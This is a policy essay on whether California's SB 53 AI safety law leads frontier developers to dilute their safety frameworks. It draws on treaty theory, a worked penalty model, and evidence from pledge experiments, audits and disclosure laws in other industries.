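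The commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* who said that the act discourages companies from discussing catastrophic risk was referring to the ban on misleading statements, particularly its effect on interviews and blog posts, where a company can always choose to say nothing. Someone replied that the act probably requires companies to say fairly detailed things about these risks, and that a penalty for false statements in bad faith is then beneficial overall. The two claims are compatible, because a chief executive may become more guarded on podcasts while the company's framework still has to cover all ten required topics. Less candour would still weaken the pressure argument, because outsiders need to know what a company really thinks of the risk to judge its framework.

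### Why a good compliance record might mean little

If companies do dilute their frameworks, official records may look excellent, because modest promises are easy to keep. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) raised this problem for international treaties. Several scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties despite little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now have 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer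 rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

States also choose which treaties to sign. To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's "depth" by how much it changed what states would otherwise have done. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow. It allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent and was highly compatible with what both sides already planned to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had far more violations, including two American aircraft carriers that were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

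SB 53 was shallow in this sense for the companies that already had frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding frontier AI bills failed and the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Compliance with such a law would probably be high whether or not it improved anything, so a year without violations would be weak evidence that it works.

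SB 53 could become deeper without any change to its text, because depth depends on what companies would have done without the law. If competition would have led them to drop their safety practices, a law that made them keep their 2025 practices would eventually require much more than they would otherwise do. SB 53 does not go that far, because companies can still amend their frameworks, but it does stop them from withdrawing the frameworks altogether.

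Treaty theory only partly supports the critics, however. In Downs and colleagues' numerical example, two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. The larger the cut, the more each state could gain by cheating. The states can sustain a cut of 5 percent by threatening to abandon cooperation for two periods, and a cut of about 37 percent by threatening to abandon it forever. Stronger punishment therefore makes more ambitious agreements possible, which is the opposite of what the dilution argument predicts.

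A state that signs a trade agreement gets something in return because the other side is bound too, whereas a company that writes its own framework binds only itself, so stronger enforcement just makes its commitments more burdensome. If each company could count on its rivals to keep comparable promises, it would lose fewer customers by being cautious and might be willing to promise more. SB 53 offers only a little of this reassurance. It holds every large developer to its own framework, but a rival's framework may require much less.

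### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose a company chooses how ambitious its framework will be, and call that level of promise s. Each unit of promise brings a reputational gain R with staff, customers and legislators. Keeping promises has a cost C. If q is the chance of being caught in a breach and F is the harm that follows, the expected penalty is qF. The company chooses s to make the following as large as possible:

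Rs − (C + qF)s²/2

The gain grows in proportion to the promise, but the costs grow with its square, because an ambitious promise is harder to keep and easier to break by accident. The company goes on adding promises until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when R = (C + qF)s. The best level for the company is therefore:

s = R/(C + qF)

Delivered safety, meaning the safeguards the company actually applies, is s multiplied by the share of its promises the company keeps. C is 10 in every row of the table.

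| Reputational gain (R) | Expected penalty (qF) | Promise (s) | Share kept (assumed) | Delivered safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.475 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.32 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.48 |

With no penalty, the company promises 0.80 and keeps half of that, so it delivers 0.40. An expected penalty of 6 cuts the promise to 0.50, which makes the framework look much weaker on paper. But the company now keeps 95 percent of its promise and delivers 0.475, so its conduct is safer. When the expected penalty rises to 15, the company keeps its whole promise but promises only 0.32, so it delivers less safety than it did with no penalty. A weaker text can therefore accompany either safer or less safe conduct, and a reader who sees only the text cannot tell which.

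Once the company keeps all its promises, a higher penalty can't prevent any more breaches and can only discourage new promises. In this example, any expected penalty above 10 leaves delivered safety below 0.40, the level the company would reach without enforcement. Greater rewards for ambition can make up the difference. With an expected penalty of 15, raising R from 8 to 10 brings delivered safety back to 0.40, and raising R to 12 brings it to 0.48. Anything that helped outsiders compare frameworks, such as a common scale for thresholds, would increase the reward for ambition.

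The company's preferences are a poor guide to which penalty is best. The formula gives it a net gain of 3.2 with no penalty, 2.0 with a penalty of 6 and 1.28 with a penalty of 15. It would therefore lobby against both penalties, even though the moderate one makes its conduct safer. So the lobbying that preceded the cut in SB 53's maximum fine does not show that the higher fine would have backfired.

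The example leaves out at least two things that favour enforcement. It treats R and qF as independent, but outsiders have more reason to reward a promise when they know someone will enforce it, so a higher penalty might raise R. It also assumes that the company never does more than it promises. A cautious company could publish a modest framework and follow a stricter one internally, in which case dilution would leave the public less informed but not necessarily less safe. The shares of promises kept are also assumptions, so the example shows that each outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

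### How much a violation costs

SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. The smallest company subject to its framework requirement takes in that much revenue about every seventeen and a half hours, and a company with revenue of $50 billion in 2026 would take it in in under eleven minutes.

It is more useful to compare the fine with the cost of keeping a promise. Suppose a new model would add 1 percent to that larger company's revenue, or $500 million a year, but the company would have to postpone the release by a week to finish a test promised in its framework. If it never recovered the lost sales, the delay would cost it about $9.6 million in revenue. The maximum fine for skipping the test is roughly a tenth of that, and if the chance of being caught were one in five, the expected fine would be at most $200,000. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an earlier draft of the bill set fines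 as low as $10,000 for small breaches and reserved its $10 million maximum for companies that knowingly broke the rules more than once and created a catastrophic risk. Even that maximum is only about as much as the company would lose from the one-week delay.

The small fine is a problem for both critics and supporters of the act. If it is too small to make a company keep its promises, it is also too small to make the company stop making them, so critics cannot easily say both that the penalty is trivial and that companies will weaken their frameworks to avoid it. Supporters who say that the act makes promises binding have the same problem, because a company that cared only about the fine would treat it as a small fee. Even if a court counted several violations in a single release, it would take dozens for the total to matter to the largest companies. Either argument works only if a breach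 also harms the company in some other way.

SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue, but Transformer pointed out that in lawsuits over actual harm, published policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" in AI development. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already carry legal force in this way under ordinary American negligence law. The sums could be enormous, since SB 53's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, a thousand times its maximum fine.

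A company that feared such a lawsuit might well avoid promising a safeguard it wasn't sure it could deliver, since victims could use a broken promise as strong evidence. But it could not protect itself just by promising little. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found fault with a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. By the same reasoning, a developer without a misuse filter might be negligent even if its framework never mentioned filters, especially if its competitors' frameworks showed that filters were practical. Negligence law therefore punishes some of the vagueness that SB 53 allows.

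Kierans and colleagues also argue that good documentation protects responsible developers. They cite research in the nuclear industry, where judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that thorough records of how a company governs itself can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. If that holds for AI, the prospect of litigation would make a detailed framework both more beneficial and riskier for a developer, and both R and qF would rise in the worked example.

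Even a lawsuit that the company wins can be expensive. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the Attorney General's lawyers could ask for the messages in which staff debated whether to skip a test. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported that OpenAI lobbied against the bill by warning legislators that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which looked simple but led to long legal battles. The comparison is a stretch, because only the Attorney General can sue to enforce SB 53, and a company lobbying against a bill has reason to exaggerate. Still, the warning suggests that OpenAI was more concerned about legal costs than about fines.

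Reputation may matter most. If the Attorney General announced that a developer had broken its own safety rules, the news would reach employees, customers and legislators who had never read a framework. The $1 million penalty would matter little by comparison. Because this publicity would follow broken commitments but not vague ones, it would give developers more reason to weaken their frameworks as well as more reason to comply with them.

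A company faces these consequences only if someone discovers the breach. After legislators removed independent audits from the bill, Transformer observed that catching a company would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Americans for Responsible Innovation also expected California to enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases. If they are right, the expected penalty is low today even for a company that fears the publicity, and California is somewhere near the top row of the table. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should increase the chance of detection. In the worked example, a moderate increase from such a low starting point makes frameworks less ambitious but companies' conduct safer.

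## Experiments on pledges, disclosure and audits

The worked example had to assume what share of its promises a company would keep at each level of penalty. Experiments can replace some such assumptions with measurements, because researchers can apply a rule to some people but not others and compare the results. A limited search found no experiments since mid-2024 on corporate AI commitments or on how readers judge them.

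*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the study closest to this question, but it has no control group. It scores sixteen companies on the eight commitments in a voluntary 2023 White House scheme, and credits only five with reporting safety evaluations. High scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But companies that signed early may have cared more about safety to begin with, so the scores can't be used to tell whether signing changed anything. The experimental evidence therefore comes from climate games, a laboratory game about hidden information, and factories in India.

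### Promises that other people grade

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country announces its own target and other countries review its progress. Safety frameworks are similar because each company writes its own promises and outsiders judge them. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether such review changes what people promise, what they do, or both.

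They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of five. Each player had five black poker chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red ones worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. Contributing a red chip beyond the first 50 therefore cost its owner €1 and brought an expected 45 cents to her and €2.25 to the group as a whole. Each player did best by keeping her red chips, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

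Before contributing, the players chose a group target and each pledged a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), and saw everyone's average grade. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, halfway through the contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

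Grading raised players' proposals and pledges more clearly than their contributions. The average player proposed a group target of about 79 chips without grading, and about 13 chips more when grading came straight after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Contributions did not rise significantly in any version. The best result came from grading at the end, where contributions were 19 percent higher than without grading and the chance of the €20 loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. If grading had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about one time in nine. With only nine or ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that grading is useless.

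This may be because players who had only pledges to judge gave better grades to people who pledged more. When grading halfway through the contributions, they ignored the pledges and graded people on what they had given so far. Most readers of a safety framework are like the early graders, because they can see what a company promises but not much of what it does. If they reward ambitious wording, companies may respond with ambitious wording but little action.

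At the end of the game, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged five chips more received grades about 0.8 points worse. This fits the dilution argument's premise that people judge a broken promise more harshly than a modest one. The argument also predicts that players who expect such grading will promise less, but pledges were higher in this version than in the one without grading, which counts somewhat against it. However, the students played for real only once, after three practice rounds, so anyone who lost marks for overpromising had no later round in which to promise less. AI companies get further chances and can learn from a rival's embarrassment. They also have lawyers and could face lawsuits, which are a harsher penalty than a bad grade.

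With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot gave a lot only some of the time. If companies behave similarly, a weak framework is quite good evidence of weak safeguards, while a strong framework is much less reliable evidence of strong safeguards. A cautious company might still do more than it promises, but the players, who were students, had less reason to do so because they risked only a grade by overpromising.

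Each group had five players, which is closer to the number of leading AI developers than to the number of countries in the Paris Agreement. In other ways, the game is less like the AI industry. Even in the version without grading, every player saw everyone's pledges and contributions, so Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect of adding a formal judgement to full publicity, not the effect of publicity itself. Players contributed chips, which anyone can count. The graders were fellow players who stood to lose the same €20, whereas the readers of a company's framework include customers, staff and legislators who can harm the company commercially or politically. The experiment didn't test how a company would respond to them.

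### Fines for breaking one's own promise

Participants in Magdeburg faced no penalty for breaking a pledge. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) added a fine, which brings its game much closer to California's adherence duty. The 371 participants, from the National University of Singapore's subject pool, played online in groups of three.

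In each round, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points for each, unless a disaster wiped out her earnings for the round. The chance of disaster rose with the square of the group's total production. If q is a player's own production and Q is the group's total, her expected earnings were:

12q × (1 − (Q/100)²)

for totals up to 100, above which disaster was certain. The group as a whole does best when each member produces about 19 units, which gives a one in three chance of disaster. Three players who each look after only their own earnings will end up at about 26 units each, where the chance is about 60 percent.

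Some groups could make agreements. Each player pledged a limit for the next three rounds, the group voted on the pledges, and each player then decided whether to join. In one version, a player who joined and exceeded her limit lost 8 points for every extra unit. Del Ponte and colleagues set this fine high enough that, if everyone had joined and pledged the level that was best for the group, nobody would have gained by exceeding that level.

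Most players joined and most kept their pledges, but the pledges were too weak to reduce emissions, with or without the fine. An official who looked only at compliance would have called the agreements a success, which is the mistake Downs and colleagues described with their school orchestras. The fine in Singapore, unlike SB 53's, was large enough to deter cheating, but players could avoid it by pledging little.

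This supports the critics' claim that a duty to keep self-written promises may achieve nothing. It gives less support to their stronger claim that the duty weakens the promises, because pledges were too weak even when there was no fine for breaking them. The players also had no already published framework that they might have to explain weakening.

Del Ponte and colleagues contrast their game with earlier ones in which groups could vote to impose automatic penalties on anyone who did not contribute in full. In those games, penalties high enough to deter free-riding raised contributions, while lower ones had mixed results. Players could not avoid the penalty by setting themselves an easier target. The contrast suggests that fines are more effective when the people subject to them do not choose the standard being enforced, although the games also differed in other ways.

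Pledges can work when somebody has the power to refuse a weak one. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) had pairs of players pledge up to 12 units each to a shared project. If both accepted the pledges, the contributions took effect automatically. If either refused, both received a fixed payment instead, 12 in the simplest version. Suppose one player pledged all 12 units and her partner pledged 6. Accepting would give her 13.5 and her partner 19.5, so refusing would lower her payoff by only 1.5 but her partner's by 7.5. A low pledge therefore risked refusal. Pairs did better with the review stage than without it, and in the simplest version the improvement lasted for all twenty rounds, whereas cooperation in such games usually decays.

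In California, nobody has a comparable power to reject a framework, and no company's promises depend on its rivals' promises. Even a vote may not be enough. The players in Singapore could also vote to reject one another's pledges, but a majority was enough, players could stay out of an agreement the group had accepted, and those who joined could still break their pledges at a price. Comparing the two experiments does not show which of these differences mattered most.

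### Readers who trust silence too much

The theory of unravelling depends on readers assuming the worst of anyone who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. A sender had private information and chose whether to share it with a receiver, who then had to act.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of senders who stayed silent, at least without repeated feedback.

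Senders can benefit from silence when receivers are too trusting. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later experiment that builds on this game, represents the quality of a firm's product by a number from 1 to 5 that only the sender sees. In an invented example on this scale, senders want receivers to guess as high as possible, and receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender says nothing. A sender with a 1 or a 2 will then stay silent, and a sender with a 3 or more will speak. If all five numbers are equally common, silent senders have an average of 1.5, so receivers overrate them by one point on average. Receivers have to learn what silent senders were hiding before they can correct this error. If they lower their guess to 1.5, a sender with a 2 will start to speak, and only senders with a 1 will stay silent, as the theory predicts.

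When a safety framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, readers rarely learn what the company decided was appropriate, so experience does little to correct an overly generous reading. This weakens the argument that companies gain nothing by hedging because readers will interpret every hedge unfavorably. A company that thinks its readers are too trusting has good reason to hedge, and the senders in the experiment judged their readers accurately.

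A vague sentence might make readers more suspicious than silence would, because it draws attention to the missing detail, or less suspicious, because it looks like an answer. I would guess that it makes most readers less suspicious, but the experiment does not show which.

Expert readers such as METR's staff should do better, because they can notice when a framework leaves out something that others contain. But expertise may not protect people who would rather not know. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) found that receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image, and no more sceptical than usual when it flattered them. An engineer who joined a developer because of its reputation for safety might read its framework just as charitably. This could matter because staff are among the outsiders' best allies in the pressure argument.

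Even perfectly sceptical readers would solve only part of the problem. In a game where the sender is given a random number, the sender can reveal or hide it but can't improve it. Such a game can therefore test whether disclosure exposes a weak company, but not whether exposure makes the company safer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about conduct comes from a field experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they chose and paid. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these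 rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. Towards the end, the researchers had readings repeated in the same way at some plants under the old system, so they could check both groups of auditors' readings against independent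 measurements.

The table gives the share of airborne particle readings, including those produced under the old system, that fell just within the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| System | Auditors' readings just within the limit | Independent readings just within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old: plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New: random assignment, central pay and repeat readings | 39% | 14% |

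Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants as over the particle limit, but independent readings showed that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. The table also shows that some misreporting continued.

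About six months after the last audit visits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because water pollution fell. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

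The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times. The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report, and they were the ones that cut their pollution. Better verification changed conduct where a serious penalty was likely. California's Attorney General has no power under SB 53 comparable to cutting off a factory's electricity.

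Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and rewards for accuracy as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each. However, reported pollution jumped when the rewards began, which suggests that the rewards helped. They also argue that the measures depend on one another. For example, repeat readings alone would do little if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a requirement in 2015. This shows that the regulator found the idea practical, but not that the reform worked as well across the state as it had in the trial.

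Illinois will have AI developers hire their own auditors from 2028, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The similarity is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that Illinois will have the same problems. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign among hundreds of plants, while a handful of AI developers may have very few qualified auditors to choose from, and each auditor will need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about a client. They also note that auditors in concentrated markets have more of a reputation to protect, but think recent American history shows that this is not enough to keep them honest.

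An engineer can check an auditor's particle measurement by repeating it. Checking whether an AI developer ran a promised test may be almost as simple, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the developer's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The plants in Gujarat also could not change the pollution limits, so once their auditors became more honest, they had to cut their emissions or risk a penalty. An AI developer in the same position could keep its safeguards and rewrite its framework to promise less.

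## What mandatory disclosure did in other industries

The plants in Gujarat had to meet pollution limits that someone else had set. Similarly, the disclosure laws that economists have studied most closely make an organisation publish how it performed against a public standard. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish plans and promises they design themselves, and the evidence on laws of that kind is thinner and less encouraging.

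### Tap water and mines

In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require local water suppliers to report every year on the contaminants in their water and any violations of federal limits. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to their customers, while smaller ones could distribute it less directly.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Before the change, the large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. The duty to mail reports cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

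A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), reached a similar figure using a different method. It followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001 and matched those serving more than 500 people, which had to publish their reports at least in a local newspaper, with smaller ones that only had to provide a copy on request. Matched suppliers were in the same region, had the same type of ownership and water source, and had similar records of past violations. The duty to publish led to about 0.04 fewer health violations per supplier per year, against an average of 0.12, a fall of about a third. The effect appeared at once and lasted until the data ended in 2001.

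The two studies disagree about whether it matters how suppliers deliver their reports. In Massachusetts, the suppliers that had to mail their reports were the ones that improved. Nationally, Baker and colleagues found no significant effect of mailing when they compared suppliers that had to mail with similar ones that only had to publish, but they found a small one when they included all the requirements in a single model.

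It is also unclear who put pressure on the suppliers. Customers could hardly switch, since nearly all the suppliers were local monopolies, and refusing to drink the water would barely reduce sales, because people drink only a tiny fraction of what they buy. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a summary of the Massachusetts work, Bennear and Olmstead suggest that suppliers feared a political reaction from residents. The national data somewhat weaken this explanation, because suppliers in richer, better educated or more Democratic counties did not consistently respond more than others, as one might expect if residents were applying the pressure. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that having to publish violations every year made operators learn and improve their processes, though they had no data on those processes. If they are right, the reports worked even though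 few readers acted on them.

The estimated effect disappears in one check, which excludes the 4,147 suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and adjusts more flexibly for supplier size. Another weakness is that the data record only violations, not contamination levels, and earlier research had found suppliers timing or choosing their samples to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could test for one kind of evasion. Adding more disinfectant kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could avoid a conspicuous microbial violation by risking a more obscure by-product violation. They found no sign of this, but by-product violations were so rare that they could have missed it.

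The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, found little improvement over the years in the reports' scope, quality or use. Conduct can therefore improve while the documents remain mediocre, which is a reason not to judge SB 53 by the text of the frameworks alone. But the water suppliers also had to obey legal limits on about 90 contaminants. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to those limits and leave open whether it could replace them.

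Mine safety offers a cleaner test of the effect of publicity, because the information was already public. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking, to require mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner also had to file a separate notice within four business days. The federal mine safety agency had been posting the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, but few people visited the site, and combining the records for all of one company's mines took some work.

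Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not. After the disclosure law took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent more at mines with SEC-registered owners, and injuries fell by 13 percent more. The two groups had followed similar trends for the previous decade. They had also responded similarly to a 2006 mine safety law that applied to both, so public anger after the disaster is less likely to explain the difference. The safety gains came with lower output per hour, which cost about 0.9 percent of revenue.

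Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its share price fell 0.41 percent on average, and mutual funds, especially those that advertised socially responsible investing, cut their holdings. The market reacted less when the same kind of citation appeared only on the agency's website.

This is encouraging for supporters of publication because it shows that giving safety information to people with leverage can change conduct, and can reduce injuries as well as paperwork offences. But the mines' safety records came from federal inspectors rather than the owners. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and judged them all by the same rules, so investors could compare owners' citations. California sends no inspectors to AI developers, and a developer's framework contains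 nothing comparable for investors to count.

### Heart surgeons who changed their patients

Publishing comparable numbers can also do harm. In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rate of each hospital's coronary bypass patients, adjusted for how ill they had been, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The figures helped patients look for a good surgeon and gave surgeons a strong reason to improve, but they also gave surgeons a reason to turn away patients who were likely to die.

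The adjustment for illness was supposed to remove that temptation, but it could cover only what the state's analysts could see, and a surgeon who examined a patient knew more. Even with a fair adjustment, a few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of the table and ruin their reputation, while a few lucky survivals would help much less. A developer deciding whether to publish a precise safety target may face a similar imbalance.

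*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Better results among bypass patients alone could have reflected either better surgery or healthier patients. The study therefore also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, since heart attacks are emergencies and hospitals had little control over who arrived with one.

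Hospital spending in the year before admission served as the measure of how ill patients were. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by about 7 percent among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and barely changed in the other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts everywhere. Surgeons in the two states had evidently shifted towards healthier patients. They also operated more often. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase.

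Among sicker heart attack patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent, and the rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point, on a base of 5.5 percent. Yet deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had a bypass, so anyone who relied on the published measure would have concluded that the policy was saving lives.

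Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off overall in the years they studied, though some of the effects were good. More of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The researchers also stress that they measured at most the first four years, and that hospitals might invest in better care over a longer period.

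An AI developer cannot turn away patients, but it has other ways to improve its published results. It designs most of its own tests, so it could choose questions on which its filters do well. It could also put more effort into the risks it must report on than into others. The risk assessment summaries that SB 53 requires developers to publish could therefore be distorted in a similar way. Detecting this would require a set of cases that the companies had not selected, comparable to the heart attack patients in Dranove and colleagues' study.

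### Plans that nobody has to carry out

Safety frameworks are plans, and regulators have long required companies to write plans. During the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Coglianese and Nash point out in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the Massachusetts legislature, for example, asked manufacturers for plans to use fewer toxic chemicals without requiring them to meet emission limits.

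Such laws need not require a company to carry out its plan, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a guide to the tools available to regulators. That makes them weaker on paper than SB 53, but they still seem to have worked to some extent. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare states with and without such laws. Plants subject to the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place.

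Those releases were the plants' own estimates, which federal officials rarely checked. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant's managers might find real ways to cut pollution once they had to look for them, or they might just make more optimistic estimates. Bennear's finding that plants were changing their processes makes real cuts more plausible, but doesn't rule out that some of the estimates also became more optimistic.

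If planning itself made the factories cleaner, critics of SB 53 have less reason to worry about modest promises, because a company could learn something useful while preparing a framework and act on it without promising to. The benefit is probably greatest for a company that has never written a framework before. Anthropic and OpenAI had been writing them for years before the law required one, so they can't have learned much from being required to plan.

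Coglianese and Nash reviewed this and other research and concluded that planning requirements should be used more, but that their results are "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" to make them the main form of environmental protection. One reason is that managers' commitment varies. They describe a study of pulp and paper mills that classified firms from "true believers", who went well beyond the law, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic obligations. A planning requirement adds little to what true believers already do, and laggards can treat it as paperwork.

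*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* explains that planning laws suit industries where technology changes fast, companies differ from one another and results are hard to measure. All three are true of AI. But these conditions also make the laws hard to enforce, because a regulator who cannot measure results or prescribe methods will struggle to tell a serious plan from a token one, and may need to inspect companies to find out whether they are carrying out their plans.

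Offshore oil regulators oversee companies' safety plans in different ways. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 workers in 1988, Britain required operators to write a "safety case" for each installation and get a regulator's approval. Norway required plans without formal approval, but its regulator and trade unions help develop them. The United States made safety plans compulsory after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 and had independent auditors review them. In all three countries someone outside the company examines the plan, which SB 53 does not require. The guide found it too early to say how well these arrangements reduced the risks of offshore drilling.

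### Statements that may admit inaction

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies that do business there and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement on slavery and human trafficking every year. The statement must describe the steps the company took to keep these out of its operations and supply chains, or say that it took none, so a company can comply with a statement close to the hypothetical framework that promises nothing. As passed, the act suggested topics for the statement but didn't require any of them. It set no fine for failing to publish, although the government could ask a court to order a company to do so.

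An independent review commissioned by the government estimated in 2019 that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying. The review recommended making the suggested topics compulsory and removing the option to report that a company had taken no steps.

Outright non-compliance would probably be less common under California's SB 53 than under the British law. That law applied to thousands of companies, and no official list named them, so a missing statement was easy to overlook. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, and journalists would notice if one had no framework. SB 53 also has penalties and requires companies to address ten topics.

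The quality of the statements is more relevant. A clothing retailer can truthfully report that it has a supplier code of conduct and trains its buyers, and a reader will still not know whether anyone in its factories is working under threat. Unlike a water supplier, the retailer does not have to find out and publish how often the harm it is supposed to prevent has occurred. An AI safety framework has the same defect if it describes a governance committee and a testing process but does not say what result would stop a release.

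### Privacy policies, the closest match

Privacy policies, unlike the pollution plans and slavery statements, come with a general duty to do what the document promises. Since 2004, California's Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites that collect personal information from the state's residents to post a privacy policy. A company violates the act if it breaks its own posted policy either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially. Like SB 53, the act requires companies to publish a document and follow it but sets no minimum level of protection, though it is more forgiving of honest mistakes.

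The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced privacy policies since the late 1990s under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, under which breaking a promise to customers counts as deception. In 2014, for example, the messaging service Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users by saying their messages would disappear, even though recipients had several easy ways to keep them. That claim was specific enough for anyone to test. A company would find it much harder to break a policy stating that it "may share information with trusted partners."

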